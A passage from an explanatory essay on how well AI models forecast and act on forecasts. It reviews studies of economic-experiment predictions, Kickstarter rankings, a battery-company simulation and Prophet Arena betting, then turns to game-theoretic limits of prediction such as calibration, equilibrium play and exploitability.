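| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Astra's squared error was about 39% lower than that of a forecaster who always predicted the average effect. Part of the remaining error came from chance variation in the experiments. Where Vivalt could subtract this variation, the advantage grew to about 55%. Astra still made large errors. The typical effect was 0.20 standard deviations (the square root of 0.040), and Astra's typical error, calculated the same way, was 0.15. Both figures are larger than the median because a few papers with big surprises dominate them.

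Leakage may explain some of this success. Paleka and colleagues recommend a gap of a few months between a model's training cutoff and the test period, but Astra's cutoff was 30 April 2026 and its test papers began in May. Economists also often present results before releasing a paper, so Vivalt searched for early disclosures and excluded the affected papers. The results from older models are more reassuring. Claude Opus 4.6, whose training data ended in August 2025, did almost as well as Astra on the same papers, and GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, still beat the simple forecasts.

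The models' uncertainty estimates were also useful. For each effect, each model gave a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges contained the result 75% to 83% of the time for five of the six models, but only 65% of the time for GPT-5.1. Wider ranges went with larger errors. These ranges can change a decision, because a funder who plans to try many programmes and expand the best may care more about how well each could turn out than about its average. Vivalt ranked the effects by each model's average forecasts, and then by the level that the model gave a 10% chance of exceeding. Switching to the second ranking changed 21% to 40% of the top tenth, depending on the model. Some of the change may reflect small, noisy studies rather than promising treatments, and the funder can't tell from the forecasts alone which ranking to use.

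Vivalt's main analysis does not include human forecasters, so it cannot show that the models beat people at this task. Vivalt argues that where no experiment exists, AI forecasts only need to be better than human guesses. Vivalt also says that AI has been doing better than people on geopolitical events, but the Forecasting Research Institute report cited as evidence says only that AI has probably caught up.

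It is also easier to know a treatment's average effect than to know when it will work. *The AI interviewer* cites a study in which Cui and colleagues tried to reproduce 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. A government considering sanctions needs to know about an interaction, namely whether sanctions would work against this neighbour, with these trading partners, this year.

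The economic experiments differ from the sanctions case in other ways too. Vivalt chose studies with detailed plans, which may be the easiest to forecast, and the models were more accurate when the plans were longer. Researchers had already devised the treatment and chosen the outcome to measure, so the models did not have to come up with options or decide which questions to ask. Shoppers also do not act in advance to counter a pricing offer, whereas a neighbouring government that expects sanctions may move its reserves abroad.

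## Tests of AI foresight and action in business and markets

A funder who ranks programmes by their forecast effects still has to decide how to spend the money. Tests set in business and betting come closer to that decision because each forecast leads to a choice about which venture to back, how to divide a research budget, or how much to bet. Researchers can then compare how well a model predicts with how well its choices turn out.

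### Ranking live ventures

AI's clearest win over people in this area comes from predictions about Kickstarter, a website where the public pledges money to proposed products. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, took 30 American technology projects that were still raising money and asked 19 models and a group of people which would raise the most. All the projects had launched after the models' training cutoffs. The models and people made their predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, using summaries of about 500 words that left out each project's name and the money it had raised so far. Three projects reached their deadlines during those three days, but the missing names made their results hard to look up.

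Each model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, for 870 comparisons in total. The projects were then ranked by how many of their 58 comparisons they won. The researchers also asked 346 managers with experience of judging business proposals to make three comparisons each, and pooled their answers into one ranking. Three current students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme, all with investment or consulting experience, ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without using any technology.

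Csaszar and colleagues scored each ranking by its correlation with the true order, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. They also imagined an investor who picks each evaluator's top five projects and calculated how much those five raised as a share of what the five most successful projects raised.

| Evaluator | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
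|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best of the three experts | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst of the three experts | 0.04 | 52% | below 50% |

Most of the GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71. The gap between Gemini and the managers is too large to attribute to chance (p = 0.001). The gap between Gemini and the best expert is less certain (p = 0.063), and it looks wider in the paper's introduction and discussion, where the expert is reported to have judged about 60% of pairs correctly. The figure in the results is 67%, which fits a correlation of 0.45 better. Three recent MBA students are also a weak stand-in for professional investors. In a second test on 26 other projects, which had no human participants, the models' correlations were slightly lower, but the strongest models mostly stayed near the top.

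The last column of the table shows that a less accurate ranking can lead to better investments. The managers ordered the projects far less accurately than the best expert, yet an investor following them would have captured much more of the money. This is because two projects, a finger-worn computer controller that raised $481,926 and a modular vacuum cleaner that raised $428,684, made up 78% of the top-five total. Anyone who left either of them out of the top five could capture at most about two thirds of that total. The managers included both, and their many mistakes concerned projects that raised little. Rank correlation counts those mistakes as heavily as missing a winner, but they would have cost an investor little. Because the share captured depends so much on two projects, it is weak evidence that the managers would do as well again.

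Csaszar and colleagues also checked whether general AI benchmarks predict success at this task. The best predictor was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. Models that scored one standard deviation higher on that exam had a rank correlation about 0.08 higher, and exam scores alone accounted for about a third of the variation between models. A test of broad knowledge and a programming test showed no clear relationship. The researchers infer that foresight depends more on connecting ideas than on recalling facts. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 19 models, five of which are versions of GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude models also came near the bottom of the AI rankings despite strong scores on most benchmarks.

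Ranking proposals is close to what venture investors do when they decide which founders to meet. But investors also have limited budgets and must decide how much each stake is worth. A product that raises $400,000 can still be a bad investment if its makers want too much for their shares. Investors can also lose deals to rivals, which could not happen in this test. The test also leaves out the work of building the product afterwards. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, adding that Kickstarter pledges are only a partial guide to a venture's success and that real managers work from messier information. They compare their result to IBM's Deep Blue beating the world chess champion in 1997, but do not claim that AI has reached that point in strategy.

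### Running a simulated company

Back Bay Battery is a business-school simulation in which the player manages a battery company for eight years. Budgets and delayed consequences are central to it. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) ran the simulation with 21 commercial and 13 open models. The company earns about 80% of its revenue from an established battery and 20% from a new technology. Each year the model receives sales figures, customer preferences and market news, and replies with 14 numbers that set prices, sales forecasts and research spending for the two technologies.

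The research budget is too small to fund everything. Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts sales of the established battery. The new technology can more than make up for the lost sales, but only after several years of steady investment that brings in almost nothing. Players end up with a shrinking company if they ignore the new technology, while those who rush into it run out of money. The simulation can also fire a player, for example after three straight years of losses or if sales fall 50% short of the player's forecast.

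Many models' training data probably included advice on how to win, since four of the six models that Allen and McDonald asked could describe the simulation in detail. The researchers therefore renamed the company, its products and its customers. When they asked the six models about the simulation under its new name, none gave useful advice.

Allen and McDonald scored each run by weighting total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology equally. They compared the models with 249 MBA students on their first attempt. Models improved steadily until early 2025, when OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, had the highest average score and several others also beat the students' average. Scores then fell, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the best forecasters in the Kickstarter test, did worse than the students. They made good profits from the established battery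 but often refused to invest in the new one, and they were fired earlier in the simulation. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, released late in 2025, also did worse than the early-2025 models. The project's results page, *BBB Benchmark*, also describes steady improvement followed by a "recent regression".

The published results of this study are more mixed than Csaszar and colleagues suggest when they cite it as showing that language models outperform people in simulations "with well-defined payoffs". The payoffs were also not well defined for the players, since nobody told the models how Allen and McDonald would score them. A model that took its job to be making money might reasonably have underfunded the new technology, but profit counts for only a third of the score.

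Allen and McDonald tested part of this explanation by rerunning the simulation with instructions to focus on the new technology. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly but still did worse than the best smaller models did without the instructions. The same instructions hurt o3-mini, which overspent on the new technology and was fired sooner. In an easier version, where players could not be fired, GPT-5 again earned high profits but little revenue from the new technology. These checks suggest a real weakness in balancing the present against the future, but they do not show what the models would have done if they had known the scoring formula.

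The comparison with the students is less controlled than the one between models. The students played without supervision, and their course had covered how new technologies displace old ones, which probably helped them. The simulation's competitors appear only as news items and falling prices, so a model never faces a rival that studies its moves.

### From a forecast to a stake

Trading on a prediction market is about the simplest way to act on a forecast, because the trader only has to choose a side and a stake. The trader must also know something the price does not already reflect, which is a separate difficulty.

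Suppose a contract costs 40 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, and a trader with $1,000 correctly believes that the chance is 50%. Every dollar staked returns $1.25 on average. Staking everything gives the highest average profit, but half the time the trader loses it all. The table shows what happens to four traders who each bet a fixed fraction of their money twice, winning once and losing once.

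| Fraction staked each time | After a win | After a loss | After one win and one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sixth | $1,250 | $833 | $1,042 |
| One third | $1,500 | $667 | $1,000 |
| One half | $1,750 | $500 | $875 |
| Everything | $2,500 | $0 | $0 |

All four have the same perfect forecast. Over many such bets, the one who stakes a sixth will almost certainly grow richer and the one who stakes half will almost certainly go broke. The best fraction for long-run growth comes from a formula known as the Kelly criterion:

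fraction to stake = (p − q) ÷ (1 − q)

Here p is the trader's probability and q is the price, so the answer is 0.10 ÷ 0.60, or one sixth.

A more accurate forecast can lead to a worse bet. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an event has a 60% chance and the contract costs 50 cents. One forecaster says 45% and another says 90%. The 45% forecast is closer to the truth and has the better expected Brier score (0.26 against 0.33). But it is below the price, so a trader who follows it bets against the event and loses 10 cents per contract on average. A trader who follows the 90% forecast bets on the event and gains an average of 10 cents.

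That advantage lasts only while the stakes are small and fixed. A trader who follows the Kelly criterion with a forecast of 90% would stake 80% of their money on each bet. Since the real chance is 60%, this overconfident trader would lose about a quarter of their remaining money per bet over the long run.

### Accuracy and returns in Prophet Arena

Yang and colleagues built Prophet Arena, a benchmark that scores models on the accuracy of their forecasts and on what those forecasts would have earned. It takes its questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The published results cover 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, about three quarters of them in sport. Every model receives the same news and the current market prices, then gives its probabilities. The benchmark then simulates spending $1 on each contract, buying whichever side is better value according to the model's forecast,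 so the models do not choose their stakes.

The table ranks seven of the 23 models, counting different reasoning settings as different models. A payout of $1 would break even.

| Model | Brier score | Accuracy rank | Average payout per $1 | Payout rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.184 | 1 | $0.94 | 6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.188 | 3 | $0.87 | 18 |
| o3 | 0.188 | 4 | $0.96 | 5 |
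| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 5 | $0.86 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 | 9 | $0.98 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 | 15 | $0.97 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 23 | $0.88 | 13 |

DeepSeek-R1 was by far the least accurate forecaster, worse than answering 50% every time, yet it lost less money than Grok 4. Across all 23 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and payout was about 0.15. With so few models, a correlation that small could easily be due to chance.

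The payouts are too noisy to rank the models reliably, so they don't show that accuracy and profit are unrelated. A contract bought for 5 cents returns $20 per dollar if it wins, so a few long shots can move a model many places. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.1 runs from $0.89 to $1.08, which overlaps with Grok 4's interval near the bottom of the table. The Brier intervals are narrower, but many models near the top are also too close to separate on accuracy.

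No model broke even on average. The market's probabilities had a Brier score of 0.187, so even the most accurate model barely improved on the prices. The test required a bet on every contract, whereas real traders can wait for a price they think is badly wrong. A model that could recognise such prices might make money with an ordinary Brier score, but Prophet Arena's main payout figure does not measure this ability.

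### Reported winnings on Kalshi

Some developers have traded with real money. FutureSearch has reportedly gained 6% on $100,000 on Kalshi since June 2026, and a developer at Preseen reportedly turned $35 into $1.94 million. Real winnings are harder to dismiss than simulated ones because the trader paid actual prices and fees, but these two reports are only anecdotal evidence of forecasting skill.

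A gain of 6% could easily be luck. A trader with no special knowledge who made 100 separate bets of $1,000 each at even odds, with no fees, would finish at least $6,000 ahead about 31% of the time. FutureSearch's bets may have been smaller, more numerous or less risky, which would make the gain stronger evidence of skill.

Luck is a much less likely explanation for any particular person who turns $35 into $1.94 million. An unskilled trader betting at fair prices has at most about a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing so, whatever the strategy. But people hear about this trader because of the result. If a million unskilled people had tried, up to about 18 could have succeeded, and nobody would have reported on the rest. The developer works for a company with a strong forecasting record, which makes skill more plausible here than for a random winner, but the size of the fortune doesn't show how much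 skill contributed.

A trading program can also profit from speed without much foresight. When news breaks, the first program to read it can buy before the price changes. In Prophet Arena, several leading models were more accurate than the market well before an event but less accurate in the final hours, when traders reacted to news faster than the models did. Yang and colleagues therefore exclude forecasts made within three hours of resolution. A live trading record includes trades made just after news breaks, and a fast program could earn most of its money from them.

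Percentage returns also depend on how much a trader has to invest, because few contracts may be for sale at a good price. Suppose a trader thinks a contract is worth 50 cents, and sellers offer 200 contracts at 40 cents, 200 at 45 cents and the rest at 50 cents or more. Buying the 400 cheaper contracts costs $170 and brings an expected profit of $30. That is an 18% return for a trader with $170, but 0.03% for one with $100,000. Someone starting with $35 can spend it all at the best prices, so FutureSearch's 6% might reflect as much skill as a far higher percentage on a small account. Prophet Arena's $1 bets avoid this problem, but they are too small to show how much money a model could manage.

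### Good forecasters and good managers

Several models took part in both Prophet Arena and the battery simulation, so their results can be compared. The table includes the models that Allen and McDonald identify as scoring above or below the MBA students' average.

| Model | Battery simulation, compared with MBA average | Brier score in Prophet Arena | Payout per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Above (best of all) | 0.195 | $0.90 |
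| o4-mini | Above | 0.196 | $0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Above | 0.194 | $0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Above | 0.224 | $0.88 |
| GPT-4o | Above | 0.198 | $0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Below | 0.193 | $0.88 |
| o3 | Below | 0.188 | $0.96 |
| GPT-5 | Below | 0.184 to 0.188 | $0.87 to $0.94 |

The three weak managers all forecast better than the five strong ones. If forecasting and managing were unrelated, this result would occur about once in 56 times. That figure overstates the evidence because the eight models are not independent cases. Newer models tended to forecast better and manage this company worse, so one change in how developers train models could explain the whole pattern. The difference in Brier score between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 is well within the margin of error, and the two studies may have used different reasoning settings. The betting payouts do not separate the weak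 managers from the strong ones at all.

Someone choosing a model to run a company by either the Kickstarter or the Prophet Arena results would have preferred GPT-5 to models that did better in the simulation. This is a reason against using a forecasting leaderboard to make that choice, but the comparison cannot show that better forecasters make worse managers. All the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the pattern may not hold for the systems that have since matched superforecasters.

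The simulation also doesn't show whether the weak managers predicted badly or chose badly. GPT-5 may have predicted that the new technology would succeed and still chosen the safer profits, or it may have failed to predict that success. Its early dismissals suggest that it sometimes misjudged its own sales, since a company making good profits is more likely to dismiss its manager for missed forecasts than for losses. To separate the two explanations, a tester could ask each model every year how likely the new technology was to succeed, then check whether its spending made sense given its answer.

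## Opponents who adapt to what is expected of them

Armies, rival companies and governments under sanctions study their opponents for patterns they can exploit. Even an accurate forecast of what they will do can lead to a bad choice, because acting on it gives them a reason to do something else. Forecasts of frost or of shoppers' response to a pricing offer don't have this problem, because frost doesn't depend on what the grower does and shoppers don't plan ahead to defeat the offer.

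### Guarding two sites

In each round of a hypothetical game, an attacker strikes either site A, which is worth 3, or site B, which is worth 1. The defender can guard only one site, and both players choose at the same time. If the attacker strikes the unguarded site, the attacker gains its value and the defender loses the same amount. An attack on the guarded site gains nothing.

| Defender's loss | Attack on A | Attack on B |
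|---|---|---|
| Guards A | 0 | 1 |
| Guards B | 3 | 0 |

If the defender always guards the same site, the attacker can always strike the other. The defender can avoid this by choosing at random, using the right odds. If g is the chance of guarding A, an attack on A gains 3 × (1 − g) on average and an attack on B gains g. A well-informed attacker will pick whichever is larger, so the defender's worst case is mildest when the two are equal:

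3 × (1 − g) = g, so g = 3/4

The defender should therefore guard A three times in four, and will lose 0.75 a round on average wherever the attacker strikes.

The attacker's odds follow the same way. If a is the chance of an attack on A, the defender loses 1 − a on average by guarding A and 3a by guarding B. These losses are equal when a is 1/4. The two strategies form the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. The attacker strikes B, the less valuable site, three times in four because the defender usually guards A.

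Suppose that 80% of past attacks hit B, and a forecaster accurately gives B an 80% chance of being next. The defender would lose 0.8 a round on average by guarding A, and 3 × 0.2, or 0.6, by guarding B. Guarding B is therefore the best response, meaning the action with the highest expected payoff given a belief about what others will do. It loses 0.15 less a round than equilibrium play. But once the attacker notices that the defender always guards B, every attack will hit A and the defender will lose 3 a round.

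A strategy's exploitability is the extra amount it loses, compared with equilibrium play, against an opponent who has worked out the best reply to it. Always guarding B has an exploitability of 2.25, always guarding A has 0.25, and the equilibrium strategy has none. If a defender always guards B, one round against an attacker who has noticed the pattern cancels the gain from 15 earlier rounds. Moving only partway towards the forecast does not improve this ratio. A defender who guards A 70% of the time loses 0.01 less per round against the old pattern of attacks, but could lose an extra 0.15 against an attacker who adapts.

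The equilibrium defender needs no forecast, and its expected loss is never more than 0.75. It also does not need to know what the attacker wants, because the calculation uses only what each site is worth to the defender.

### A forecaster who keeps updating

Updating the forecast after every attack may not protect the defender. Suppose the record contains 100 attacks, 20 of them on A, and the defender uses A's share of all attacks so far as the forecast. Guarding B is the best response as long as that share is below 25%. An attacker who knows this can hit A seven times before the share passes 25%, at 27 attacks out of 107. The defender loses 21 in those seven rounds, compared with an average of 5.25 under equilibrium play. The extra loss of 15.75 exceeds the 15 that the defender would have saved by guarding B for the first 100 rounds.

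After that, the attacker can repeat a four-round cycle. While A's share is above 25%, the defender guards A, so the attacker hits B, which lowers the share. When the share reaches 25%, the two sites are tied. If the defender breaks ties by guarding B, the attacker hits A, which raises the share again, and three more hits on B bring it back to 25%. Every attack succeeds, so the defender loses 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 in each cycle, an average of 1.5 a round, which is twice the equilibrium loss.

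Yet the defender's forecasts look excellent. They stay close to 25%, and A receives 25% of the attacks. A calibration check that sorts forecasts into ten bands, like the one Bosse and colleagues used, would show almost no miscalibration.

### When forecasting earns more

Against an opponent who does not adapt, an accurate forecaster does better than the equilibrium defender.

| Chance of an attack on A | Best response | Forecaster's average loss | Equilibrium defender's average loss |
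|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Guard B | 0 | 0.75 |
| 10% | Guard B | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 25% | Either | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | Guard A | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 100% | Guard A | 0 | 0.75 |

If the forecast is right about the current round, the best response to it does at least as well on average as equilibrium play. The danger is an opponent whose behaviour is about to change. But many opponents have lasting habits. Some cannot see which site the defender guards, and others attack only once and have no chance to learn. A defender who insisted on equilibrium play against them would give up an advantage.

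The equilibrium guarantee is also limited to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In the sanctions case, both governments might prefer a negotiated withdrawal to a long dispute, and there may be several stable outcomes. A government could know all of these outcomes without knowing which one its neighbour expects, so it would still need to anticipate the neighbour's behaviour.

Against an equilibrium attacker (the 25% row), a forecast of exactly 25% has the best possible expected Brier score, 0.1875, but it doesn't help the defender choose, because both choices have the same expected loss.

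### Calibration without knowledge

The updating defender had well-calibrated forecasts without understanding the attacker at all, which is an example of a general result. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game in which Nature picks the data and the forecaster picks a method. Nature can defeat a forecaster who cannot randomise, for instance by sending rain exactly when the forecaster gives it less than a 50% chance. But randomising allows the forecaster to bring stated probabilities and observed frequencies as close together as desired, whatever the data.

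*Calibration*, a later survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), gives a short proof that there is a randomised forecasting method that is calibrated however Nature generates the weather. If Nature had to reveal its method in advance, including any randomness, a forecaster could calculate the chance of rain each day, round it to, say, the nearest percentage point, and be almost perfectly calibrated. By the minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, a player in a game of pure conflict who may randomise can guarantee as good an average result without knowing the other side's strategy as with that knowledge. The forecaster can therefore do as well by randomising, even if Nature reveals nothing. The same theorem explains why the defender in the two-site game can hold the loss to 0.75 without knowing how the attacker chooses.

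*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) describes a simple way to achieve calibration, which is to choose each forecast so that its error tends to offset earlier ones. If past forecasts of rain were too high, the next ones tend to be too low. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because it repairs the past record and predicts nothing about tomorrow. They add that the good calibration of superforecasters is unsurprising, although they do not claim that superforecasters consciously use such a method.

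The 1998 theorem assumes a long run of forecasts and requires Nature to choose each outcome without seeing that day's random draw. Under those conditions, good calibration alone is no evidence of knowledge, but poor calibration is still informative. Foster and Vohra's survey quotes Tetlock's finding that optimistic pundits gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that came true only 15% of the time, a clear sign that their judgment was flawed.

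A good Brier score is harder to achieve than good calibration because the Brier score also rewards forecasters for distinguishing events that happen from those that do not. For this reason, Foster and Hart (2022) conclude in *Calibeating* that testers should judge expertise by the Brier score and not by calibration alone.

Even the Brier score has no natural pass mark, because the best achievable score depends on how predictable the events are. The survey describes a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that end after a finite number of forecasts and nearly always pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. For any such test, there is a randomised method that will probably let a forecaster who knows nothing about the events pass too. Working out that method may take an unrealistic amount of computing. Comparing forecasters with one another can also help, because if one of two forecasters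 knows the true probabilities, a fairly simple test can identify which one. This is a reason to prefer relative measures, such as Metaculus's peer scores, to any fixed threshold for expertise. But if neither forecaster knows the true probabilities, both may still be able to pass.

Calibration is still useful to someone who has to act on another person's forecasts. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose old sales model was poorly calibrated, so the staff who placed orders had learned to buy more than it suggested. When the company installed a more accurate and better calibrated model, it lost money until the staff stopped making that correction. With calibrated forecasts, one team can predict demand and another can decide what to buy, without either needing to understand the other's work. This division suits a retailer because its customers do not change their purchases to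 spoil its plans. In the two-site game, however, the team choosing where to put the guards must also consider what the attacker will learn from its choices.

### When both players are calibrated

In *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, Foster and Vohra (1997) study repeated games in which both players forecast each other and act on their forecasts. They assume that each player's forecasts are calibrated and that each player chooses a best response to the current forecast, ignoring any effect on later rounds and breaking ties by a fixed rule. Under these conditions, the long-run pattern of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

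A correlated equilibrium is easiest to picture with an umpire who draws a pair of moves from a probability distribution that both players know, and privately tells each player only their own move. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying while the other obeys. In repeated play, the players don't need an umpire because they can both see the past rounds and use them to coordinate.

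In the two-site game, the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium. So if both sides are calibrated and always play best responses, the defender's average loss approaches 0.75. The defender could have secured the same average loss from the first round without any forecasts.

A calibrated defender also has some protection when the attacker is not playing this way. When the forecast for A is 20%, A receives 20% of the attacks, so guarding B loses 0.6 on average. When the forecast is 40%, guarding A also loses 0.6 on average. No forecast leads to an average loss above 0.75. The updating defender lost twice that because the forecasts it used were calibrated only when grouped together. The attacker always hit A when the forecast was exactly 25% and always hit B when it was slightly higher. The protection requires calibration at each separate forecast value, which a public calibration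 chart with ten bands cannot confirm.

Foster and Vohra show that the tie-breaking rule matters too. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players forecast a 50% chance of heads in every round, which makes their own two moves equally good. Both show heads on even-numbered rounds and tails on odd-numbered ones. Their forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the coins always match, so the same player loses every round. The theorem excludes this case by requiring a player to respond to the same forecast with the same move each time.

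Calibration also does not determine how well the players do. In almost every game, players using calibrated forecasts can reach any of the correlated equilibria, depending on the forecasting method, and these equilibria can have different payoffs. Foster and Vohra discuss a game by Lloyd Shapley whose Nash equilibrium gives each player an average payoff of 1/3 a round, while another correlated equilibrium gives each of them 1/2. Players may not need forecasts to reach a correlated equilibrium. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* describes a method in which players adjust their strategies according to how much they regret past moves, without sophisticated prediction.

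### The conflict between predicting and optimising

Calibration concerns averages over many rounds. Predicting what a particular opponent will do next is harder, and two further results show that doing so can conflict with choosing the best move.

In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1997) studied players who begin with beliefs about each other's strategies, update them during the game, and choose the best strategy given those beliefs. In the working version, he starts by observing that no prediction rule works against every opponent. If opponents can move left or right, then for any rule there is a possible opponent who goes left whenever the rule gives left a chance of 50% or less, and right otherwise. Against that opponent, the rule's probabilities are wrong by at least 50 percentage points every time. So players can learn to predict only some of the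 strategies they might face, and Nachbar asks whether sensible players would use only those strategies.

His example is matching pennies. Each player believes the other is following one of three strategies: always heads, always tails, or a fair coin toss every round. Each player's best plan is then to watch the opponent's first move, assume the opponent will keep repeating it, and play the winning reply from then on. But this plan is not one of the three strategies, so each player does something the other had ruled out.

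In the example, one player happens to show the same side in every round. The opponent predicts this and wins every round from the second onwards. The loser has seen the winner show one side in the first round and the other in every later round, and can explain this only as coin tossing. However long the winner's run of identical moves becomes, the loser still believes the next one is a 50–50 chance.

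Adding strategies to the list does not solve the problem, because the best plan becomes more complicated as the list grows and stays outside it. Nachbar's theorem assumes that both players know the payoffs, that the game repeats forever, and that players value later rounds less than earlier ones. It also assumes that the list is neutral, which roughly means that a player who considers one strategy possible also considers simple variants of it possible, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. The theorem holds for matching pennies and several other games however patient the players are, but for a wider class of games it also assumes that they are impatient.

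The conflict does not arise in every game. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players need only be able to learn the strategies that would be optimal to play, not every strategy on the list. With that weaker requirement, rational players can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games, including coordination games, in which players benefit from matching each other's choices.

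In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) drop the restrictions on the players' beliefs and add uncertainty about payoffs. In their version of matching pennies, the prizes are an ice cream cone, a milkshake, a coke and a bag of chips, and neither player knows how much the other likes each one. Suppose the player who wants a match predicts tails and therefore plays tails. If the other player is also good at predicting, she will foresee this and play heads, which makes the first prediction false.

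Both players could predict well only if at least one of them chose at random and the other knew the odds. But a strictly rational player randomises only when both moves have exactly the same expected payoff. If she thinks her opponent will play heads with probability 0.127, for example, the values she places on the four prizes would have to make both moves equally good at exactly that probability, and the chance of that is zero.

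The full theorem also covers far-sighted players. It applies to two-player games of almost pure conflict in which every equilibrium requires both sides to randomize over all their moves, and each player's payoffs vary by small random amounts that the other cannot see. If the players are perfectly rational and learn only from each other's observed actions, with probability one at least one of them never learns to predict the other, whatever learning method they use. The two-site game would qualify if each side were slightly unsure how much the other valued the sites.

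Perfect rationality is a strong assumption, and Foster and Hart show that the difficulty eases when players need only choose approximately best responses. The theorem also doesn't affect a defender who guards A three times in four for safety, since that defender is not trying to predict. But it makes any forecasting score that a player earns during a game harder to interpret, as in experiments that ask players to state their beliefs about each other's next move. A player may score poorly from lack of skill or because the opponent was adapting. A player may also score well only because the opponent was predictable, and could do worse against the next one.

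### Bystanders and participants

Many forecasting questions concern people who are trying to outwit each other. Examples include whether Russia and Ukraine will agree to a ceasefire and whether Iran will give notice of leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the forecaster is usually a bystander, and the people involved are unlikely to change their actions to make an AI system's forecasts on ForecastBench wrong.

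Some questions are easier because they depend on average behaviour. Foster and Young stress that their theorem is about prediction by the players themselves, and that an outside observer may still find regularities in the averages. Someone who watched the two-site game in equilibrium could forecast a 25% chance that the next attack will hit site A and a 62.5% chance that it will hit an unguarded site, and nobody could improve on those figures. Averages also help a lot with ForecastBench's questions about numbers of battles.

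Other questions do test strategic understanding. A bystander who sees that the defender has guarded B for months, and suspects that the attacker has noticed, should raise the probability of an attack on A before one happens. This takes reasoning about what each side believes about the other, and it would earn a better score than keeping the forecast at 20%. A high score on many such questions would be good evidence that a system can anticipate events, including how opponents adapt. But if only one question in 100 involves a surprise switch to A, a system that always forecasts 20% will have a Brier score only about 0.006 worse than one that foresees the switch, even though the defender loses 3 in that round.

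A bystander's score also does not measure whether others could predict the forecaster. Suppose that, as defenders, one AI system would always guard B and another would choose at random, guarding A three times in four. As bystanders, they could submit the same forecasts about other people's wars and get the same score, although the first has an exploitability of 2.25 and the second has none. The score does not test whether a system can hide its intentions, vary its behaviour, or recognise that an opponent is studying its past choices.

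A forecaster's record may also stop being a reliable guide once a government begins to act on the forecasts. The 80% share of attacks on B arose while the defender was behaving in a certain way, and a change in the guarding could change the attacks. In the sanctions case, an adviser might correctly expect, from past disputes, that the neighbour will leave its reserves in foreign banks. If the neighbour learns that the government freezes reserves whenever its adviser says this, it will move them first. (Published forecasts can also alter events directly, which is a separate problem.)

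An AI adviser could be especially easy to anticipate, because a neighbouring government with access to the same commercial model could give it the same news and probably get similar advice. Foster and Hart describe forecasting methods that remain calibrated, in a slightly weaker sense, even when the other side sees each forecast before acting. Such a method would protect the adviser's calibration score, but a government that always chose the best response to a forecast its opponent could see would still reveal its next move.

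## Scoring predictions of the other side's moves inside a game

Combining a forecasting test with a game can show whether a losing player predicted badly or chose badly. Before each move, the player gives a probability for each of the opponent's possible next moves. Economists call these probabilities elicited beliefs. The player then moves, and the tester scores the probabilities against what the opponent did.

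### Prediction loss and response loss

Let q be the true probabilities of the opponent's next move, p the probabilities the player states, and a the action it takes. Write U(a, q) for the average payoff of a when the opponent moves according to q, and BR(p) for the best response to p. The player's shortfall is the gap between the best available payoff and its own:

U(BR(q), q) − U(a, q) = [U(BR(q), q) − U(BR(p), q)] + [U(BR(p), q) − U(a, q)]

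The first bracket is the prediction loss, the payoff a player loses by best-responding to its stated belief when that belief is wrong. The second is the response loss, the payoff it loses by not best-responding to that belief.

In one coordination game, two players each pick one of two options. A player earns 10 if both pick its favourite, 7 if both pick the other player's favourite, and nothing if they pick differently. A player does best by picking the other player's favourite whenever the chance that the other player will pick it is above 10/17, or about 59%. In this example, the other player is certain to pick it.

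| Stated chance that the other player picks its favourite | Player's choice | Payoff | Prediction loss | Response loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Own favourite | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 50% | Own favourite | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 50% | Other's favourite | 7 | 7 | −7 |

The players in the first two rows both earn nothing, but one foresaw the mismatch and insisted anyway, while the other acted sensibly on a poor forecast. The player in the third row did well by ignoring its own forecast, so its two losses cancel out, and a tester who looked only at the total would miss both. (If the true chance were 90%, the player in the first row would lose 5.3 a round on average, still entirely in response.)

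Forecasts of 60% and 99% both have a prediction loss of zero here, so the tester needs to report the Brier score as well as the two losses.

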